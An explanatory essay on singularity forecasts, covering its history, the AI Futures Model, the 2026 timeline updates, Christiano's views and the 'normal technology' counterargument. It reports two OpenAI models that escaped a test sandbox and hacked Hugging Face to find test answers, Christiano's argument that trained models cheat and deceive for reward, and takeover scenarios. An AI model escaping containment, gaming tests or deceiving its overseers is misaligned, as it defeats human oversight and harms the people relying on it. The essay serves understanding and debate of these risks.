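# Is the Singularity Imminent? The Evidence on Fast AI Progress and How to Judge It

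## What the singularity means and what would count as imminent

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world too fast for people to predict or steer. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for most of the time since then it was discussed mainly by science fiction writers and a few mathematicians. In 2026 the heads of large AI companies began to use the word to describe the present. Some well-informed forecasters expect the period to begin within a year or two. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier powerful technologies did. They disagree about both the evidence and the meaning of the word. People use "singularity" for at least three different things, and a date predicted for one may be a bad estimate for the others.

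### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" is a metaphor from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, for instance because a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In physics, it is where gravity grows so strong that the equations for spacetime stop making sense, which the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future likens to dividing by zero.

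The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay for the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His one sentence on the matter doesn't mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, however fast.

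The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

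The argument has a gap. Even if machines can design better machines, each new one may be a smaller improvement than the last if each step is harder than the one before. Whether progress accelerates or tapers off depends on quantities that the definition does not specify.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its modern meaning in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Its essential feature was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He compared the gap between such minds and us to the rough gap between us and animals, which adapt at the speed of natural selection while we can try things out in our heads. Vinge argued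 that we would have to discard our models of the world after that point. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has four years left.

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Computer performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up." People would probably think of the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

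Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which rests on his "law of accelerating returns", a claim about smooth trends. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). They place the singularity about sixteen years after human-level AI, whereas Vinge had expected minds beyond the human level "shortly thereafter".

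### Three claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorted these earlier ideas about the singularity into three schools and described a mild and a strong form of each (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The first school, with Kurzweil as its best-known member, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates. On this view, the next few decades will bring more change than people expect, because they assume the pace of the last few will continue. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

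Vinge's school holds that minds better than ours will make the future fundamentally different from the past. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as it does. The example also shows the limit of the claim, because a spectator who can't predict the moves can still guess who will win.

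The third claim is Good's intelligence explosion. The mild form is that better minds can build better minds, creating a feedback loop that has never existed before. The strong form is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction, until intelligence is far above human level.

Yudkowsky observed that the mild forms support one another, while the strong forms tend to contradict one another. For example, extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, means predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. It also requires assuming that the new minds will do research no faster than people did.

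Any of the three can be true alone. If computing power and software kept doubling at a fixed rate, with people in charge of the research, each decade would bring more change than the last, but there would be no explosion, and people could extrapolate the trend to estimate roughly when things would happen. If companies slowly built a superhuman mind by human effort, and it proved no good at improving itself, the future would be hard to foresee even without an explosion. An explosion could also take place inside a few companies while courts, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before, at least for a while.

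The definition at the start of this section is closest to Vinge's. An intelligence explosion is usually proposed as the cause of the singularity rather than the singularity itself, and how fast the world outside the laboratory changes is a separate question.

### The milestones that forecasts use

Careful forecasters usually give a date for a recognisable milestone rather than for "the singularity", and the choice of milestone matters a great deal. Much of the current vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones including an "automated coder" and superintelligence. A later update from the group defines the automated coder by what a company would give up for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter TheZvi, explains two more of the group's terms, "superhuman AI researcher" and "top-expert-dominating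 AI".

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it would show first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Inside an AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Inside an AI company |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people; definitions vary | Tests and trial use |
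| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | Tests and trial use |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Tests, scientific results |
| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution | Society at large |
| Visible economic transformation | Output, jobs or prices move far outside their usual range | National statistics |

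The upper rows describe what a system can do, and the last two describe its effects on everyone else, which may come years later. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has reached all the workplaces that could use it.

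Two people can therefore expect the same future and give dates many years apart, because one is dating an advance in the laboratory and the other a change in national economic statistics. Converting one date into the other requires a theory of what happens in between, and the theories conflict. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treated a related step as an open question in a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters". It asked them how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

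Besides economic milestones, Mowshowitz's list of possible milestones includes the point after which human decisions no longer affect how things turn out. He expects people to lose that influence gradually. This point could pass before ordinary life looked any different, which is a reason not to judge by everyday appearances alone.

From here on, "imminent" means that the singularity begins within about three years, by the end of 2029, though its full consequences may come later. A Forbes analysis, relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, lists reasonable signs that it has begun: AI carries out most of the research cycle while the human share keeps shrinking, gains in one field carry over to others, and each generation of AI helps build a markedly stronger successor in less time than the last. A superhuman AI researcher before 2030 would be strong evidence that the singularity had started,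 while a stock market boom or a wave of layoffs would be weak evidence because ordinary technologies also produce those.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said these words in an interview that Morse (2026) released on 25 July 2026 as *How to Start a Startup*, an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They had then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test they were taking.

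ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took "singularity" to mean that AI can now improve itself. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) used a similar test and said the singularity had not arrived because AI could not yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI would instead have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

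Altman seems to have meant none of these things. In the same interview, quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, much as he had in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He had also predicted, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030, so he can hardly have believed in July that Good's machine already existed. At the time of the interview, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%. Those odds are consistent with what Altman said, because a company can be on a steep curve without announcing AGI.

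Almost nothing could refute a claim that the singularity has begun in Altman's sense of the word. He describes a steep curve with no marked starting point, so he can place the start wherever he likes, and he has a commercial interest because he sells the product. By the definition used here, the singularity had not yet arrived in July, because people could still switch the models off and foresee the next year in outline, although the claim about foresight is open to argument.

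### How to read a forecast date

A forecast of when a milestone will be reached should be a probability distribution, which spreads probability over many dates. Here is an invented example, as seen from December 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
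| 2032–2035 | 16% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2031. The chance that the milestone is imminent is 38%. A journalist could truthfully report that this forecaster thinks 2028 is the most likely year, that she gives even odds of the milestone arriving by 2031, or that she thinks it will probably not happen this decade. The mode comes before the median because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow but could take decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates. The forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives.

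This confusion has affected how people read *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project named the scenario after a year its members thought especially likely, and some readers took that year for a median. In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, partly to correct newspapers that had misread its numbers. One had compared an earlier figure with the new median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians, or its new most likely year, very prominently.

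How far to trust the percentages depends partly on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. One outcome shows very little about this. Good was wrong about the twentieth century, but a well-calibrated forecaster who says "more probable than not" and means 55% will still be wrong nearly half the time. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on a third of days, someone who gives a one-in-three chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Nobody has a track record on the singularity, since it can begin only once, but we can check how the same forecasters did on smaller questions that have already resolved.

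### Where the views part

People who agree on a milestone and state their forecasts as probabilities still disagree on several questions. The first is whether measured AI ability will keep rising at its recent pace, speed up, or follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The second, which Good's argument leaves open, is whether each gain in AI makes the next gain easier by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The third is how much AI is already speeding up AI research. AI can write a great deal of code without speeding up research much if people then have to wait for their experiments to finish.

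The last is the passage from capability to economic change, about which forecasters can disagree widely even when they agree on all the test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how well rising test scores indicate how far off AGI is.

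## The case that it is imminent

People who expect the singularity before 2030 usually argue from four premises. The AI Futures Project relies on something close to this argument, and so does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible.

1. AI capability is rising along a steep, measured trend.
2. AI research is itself work of the kind that AI is learning to do: writing code, running experiments and judging which ideas deserve a trial.
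3. AI already contributes enough to that research to change its pace.
4. Nobody can see a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop the loop soon.
5. So many years' worth of progress could fit into months.

The conclusion also requires that the help from each gain in AI outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, a condition Good's argument left open.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability. On three of them, progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would allow. Two straight lines, with the later one steeper, fit best, and the change seems to come from models trained to reason. This is a step up to a faster pace, a weaker result than continuous acceleration. Christiano prefers a test using freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio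 de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto that AI did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now does about 40%.

His main evidence that research itself is within AI's reach comes from mathematics. He argued that AI brought more progress to mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports, and he asked what would happen if machine learning had a month like that. He thinks the two fields are much alike. Machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention, because Anthropic and OpenAI both want to automate it. The difference in computing power matters a good deal because a computer can check a formal proof with little of it, whereas testing a new training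 method usually means training a model.

METR estimated in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people still direct Anthropic's development work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

The evidence on bottlenecks is thinner. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in its conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (TheZvi) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the investigators' tentative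 judgment for the fourth premise.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company. In the model, AI capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Forecasting a milestone therefore means estimating how much effective compute it requires and when the company will have that much.

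The first milestone is the automated coder. To estimate what it requires, the original version of the model starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. The group extends the trend in time horizons and guesses how long the horizon must be before a company could do without its programmers.

Extending the trend line would give a date, but the group sees reasons the trend may change. Investment, chip production, energy and recruitment may not keep growing as they have, which would slow progress, while AI's help with research would speed it up. The group also thinks the trend must eventually curve upward even without that help, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon. The model runs many simulations with different settings to show how much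 these uncertainties affect the forecast.

Fast coding gets experiments running sooner, but someone still has to choose them. The model tracks this as a separate skill, research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It places an AI's taste on the range found among human researchers. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves the AI a fixed distance up that range, and a formula uses its position to calculate how much value it gets from each experiment. By August 2026 the group's members were assuming that the best researcher gets roughly four times as much from an experiment as the median one. As the AI improves, it replaces the researchers whose taste it has surpassed, weakest first, so the company's average taste rises slowly and then quickly. Once the AI matches the best human researcher, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher.

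Partial automation feeds back long before that point. AI coders add to the company's supply of programming labour, so it can run more experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by taste to get research effort, R, and research effort improves software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

The exponent β sets how quickly further improvements get harder as the software gets better. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste and so raises R again.

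The coding part of this loop weakens with time because a company has limited computing power for experiments. Once its programmers, human or artificial, can keep all of it busy, adding more of them helps little. Better taste can keep the loop going because it gets more out of the same chips. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard. If each doubling also makes the AI's experiments 2.5 times as valuable, the next one takes 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If the experiments become only 1.5 times as valuable, the next doubling takes a third longer and progress slows. In the group's simulations, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes a few months at the fastest, and at the slowest it stalls until the company gets more computing power.

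The group says openly that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The guesses include:

- the time horizon that an automated coder needs
- whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially
- how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, and how fast it improves after that
- how badly a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back the research

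Some of these assumptions shift the forecast date by a decade. If the time horizon grows only exponentially, the December 2025 version does not predict an automated coder until 2042.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether the model's complexity was responsible for its results by reducing it to a few equations, and finds the conclusions fairly robust to the change. Large uncertainties remained about how to measure progress in algorithms and how a gain in effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can do. The result suggests that an odd formula isn't producing the early dates, but it does less to address doubts about the inputs, since the simpler model also relies on guesses.

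The forecasters also apply their own judgment to the model's output. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put the arrival of an automated coder more than a year later than the model did, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of the intelligence explosion than on the date of the automated coder.

### Changes to the method in 2026

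The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the same method but changed the inputs. The group now put the doubling time of the time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, and lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At that doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone forward by about seven months. The requirement changed because the group changed its opinion about what a given time horizon means, which no new measurement could have settled.

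By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons as a measure. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives.

Their favourite measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028.

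The forecast depends most on the doubling time. If the uplift in August was 1.2, as some measurements suggested, the date is about a year later. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030. Kokotajlo got a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff and lengthened it partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

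The other alternative extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The group then guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from all three measures. Their agreement is some evidence for the date, though the group conceded that it might have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed its existing views.

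The model also now allows for the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers improve the methods, which makes a very fast explosion less likely. The group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development should therefore expect later dates than the group's, even if she agrees with every other assumption.

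### The November forecasts

METR's estimate for Anthropic came out on 5 November 2026. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November. If experiments still have to wait for chips, staff must become more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress that much.

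Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in TheZvi.

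The group used several methods to reach its new dates.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | The recent pace continues, with no further push from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Staff productivity | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | AI's share of research tasks keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
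| Speed-up per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds a larger factor than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If those sources overstate the speed-up, most of the dates in the table are too early.

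The last method keeps only the simulations that match METR's figure. These reach the milestone early because AI research taste usually starts higher in them, typically equalling a median researcher's by September 2026, and because automation speeds up their progress more. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. This filtering is a reasonable way to update on a surprising result if the model is sound. But a result that was very unlikely under the model may also mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. The authors looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

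The median moved three years because of one report, and it could move back. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the 80% share attributed to AI is a guess. At the low end of that range, the same 80% share would mean that AI's contribution was a speed-up of only about 1.24 times.

Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument but not the group's dates. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He also thinks METR's report should not have surprised anyone who believed what the companies were saying about their own progress.

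Others who expect very capable AI soon allow more time. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Both timelines are still imminent, or very close to it, by the definition used here.

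### Christiano's argument

Christiano reaches similar conclusions without a formal model. He led AI safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, though he speaks only for himself. For years he was one of the best-known defenders of the view that AI would take off slowly. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Those figures were for a different milestone, so they can't be compared directly with his current ones, but his outlook has clearly changed.

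Paul Christiano explained his view in the Hinton Lectures, three talks that began in Toronto on 9 November 2026, and then in a new interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (TheZvi, 2026). Christiano names two recent reasons for expecting faster progress: how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress has roughly doubled in speed over the last six to twelve months. He finds the doubling striking because it already includes the effects of scarce computing power and of problems getting harder, the usual reasons for expecting the acceleration to fade. In November he put the probability of sustained acceleration at around two thirds, up from about even two months earlier, but warned that the data deserve little confidence.

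The rest of his argument is much like the AI Futures Project's. As AI takes over research, the quantity and quality of the labour that goes into improving AI both increase, and a decade of progress could take a year. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to BetaKit, he told the Toronto audience that, based on the pace of progress since 2018, by 2030 there could be billions of AI systems that think far faster than people and beat the top human in every field. He accepts that the present pace must end someday but sees no evidence that it will end within four years.

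All of that concerns capability, whereas the claim that made headlines is that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military.

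For that to happen, capable AI systems must also have goals that bring them into conflict with people, and they must win. Christiano argues that training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that such models increasingly cheat and deceive to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly. He treats the attack on Hugging Face in July as a small rehearsal. The models took control of the machines running their test, and in his view they mainly lacked the ambition to go further and the habit of seeing people as obstacles.

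Mowshowitz suspects that many readers will reject this step. An AI that has secured its reward might stop there, or people might notice the problem while they can still reverse it. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano about 2027 and still think a takeover unlikely. It is harder to disagree with him about 2027 and still expect a takeover, because a takeover would probably require much more capable AI.

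Christiano's numbers are consistent with this distinction. He says that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly 50%. Multiplying that by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives about 17%, and he told Patel that without precautions that slow development, the risk over the next year would be well above 10%. Allowing for realistic caution, he called it closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. The two large updates he describes since then are both about speed, so his alarm seems to have grown mainly because he expects powerful AI sooner. He insists that all these figures are subjective opinion and that none comes from a model or a set of comparable cases.

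The claim about capability matters more to whether a singularity is imminent, because AI could change the world too fast to predict even if it stayed obedient. A takeover would also put events beyond human control.

### What would prove the case wrong

The case depends most on its second and fourth premises, that AI can learn all of AI research and that no bottleneck will stop it. If capability growth only slowed to its earlier pace, the milestones would come later but might still come fairly soon. METR's simplified model projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by 2035 at the growth rates of early 2026.

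The second premise depends on research taste, and early evidence supports the premise. Preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research, which Lifland and colleagues cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on research taste, but only in tasks whose answers a grader can check. Much of a good researcher's value lies in deciding what to do when the answer won't be clear for months. It would be evidence against the premise if AI kept getting better at code while its choice of experiments stopped improving, so that companies still needed their best researchers to set the direction.

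The claim about bottlenecks would fail if companies had far more AI labour but made little extra progress. If AI were proposing and coding several times as many experiments by late 2027 as it does today, but capability were rising no faster, then chips, data or good ideas would be holding the loop back. Testing this requires figures from inside the companies, and Anthropic has already withheld some of the most useful ones.

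Evidence against the third premise would weaken the November forecasts most immediately. If similar investigations at other companies found a speed-up of only 1.2, or traced Anthropic's acceleration to a one-off improvement in training, the main reason for moving the dates to 2027 would disappear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, argues that benchmarks already overstate the trend. The length of real tasks that AI handles reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that gap keeps widening, the steep trend on METR's chart measures something other than the ability to do research.

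The conclusion can fail even if every premise holds. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The clearest sign that he is right would be if equal gains in capability took longer and longer after AI had taken over most of the research. That evidence would come late, because nobody can observe a fully automated research loop until one exists. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is easier to check. It will be proved right or wrong by the end of next year, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development first, which would leave it untested.

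## The case that AI is a normal technology

Even if an AI company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, some well-informed people expect the rest of the world to take decades to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By coincidence, it came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as opposites since.

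Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter on that scale. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without any technical breakthrough, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. A normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. In a September 2025 guide to the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that AI companions and delusions fed by chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent never happened. So they could accept that AI will change society in ways nobody can predict, but they deny that it will do so too fast for people to steer.

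Some critics think the label "normal technology" hides how strange a future the view allows. In the July 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses another interview, in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the view itself is a claim about the speed of change.

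### From a new model to a changed economy

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of the many stages between a more capable AI and a changed society takes time. Narayanan illustrates these stages in slides of the same title, using software as the example.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments on people |
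| Building products | An AI code editor | An able model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, professions and laws have to change, often together |

The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Electricity shows why diffusion can be the slowest part. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors. Better power stations would not have removed the need for that redesign.

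Caution slows the adoption of AI further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, quotes this evidence at length.

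The AI Futures Project answers that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest will determine the pace. Many doctors already consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most such use is mundane, like transcribing dictated notes, and that access to AI is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

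The group's better answer is that its scenario needs only three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so slow adoption by hospitals can't hold up an intelligence explosion. The group then expects superintelligent AI to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That second step is much weaker, because a cleverer plan would not by itself get the people involved to agree. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

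Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of a slow feedback loop. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Cars also improved by driving, gathering data and driving again, but they needed more than two decades because each round had to be safe before companies could attempt a larger one. The AI Futures Project argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from AI learning inefficiently from data, which could improve. That answers only part of the argument, because fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a great many miles to show that a car causes fewer of them, however quickly it learned.

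Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on invention as well. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that the field's central ideas are replaced any faster, since researchers in crowded fields tend to stick to established ones. They expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The forecasters also expect no such moment, but the continuous growth they project is very steep.

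How much this history proves depends on whether AI is comparable to electricity. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that a technology is like earlier ones, because something unprecedented can also arrive gradually. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude that the two camps disagree more about the history of technology than about AI. As a reason to be wary of extrapolation, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal output and predicted in 1909 that by 2025 progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

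### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence", as usually conceived, is incoherent because nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone rank them on a single scale. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People became powerful by mastering tools while their brains stayed much the same, and AI is another tool. So they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

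The AI Futures Project responds by citing a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent system would also be very powerful, because power depends on what people let the system control.

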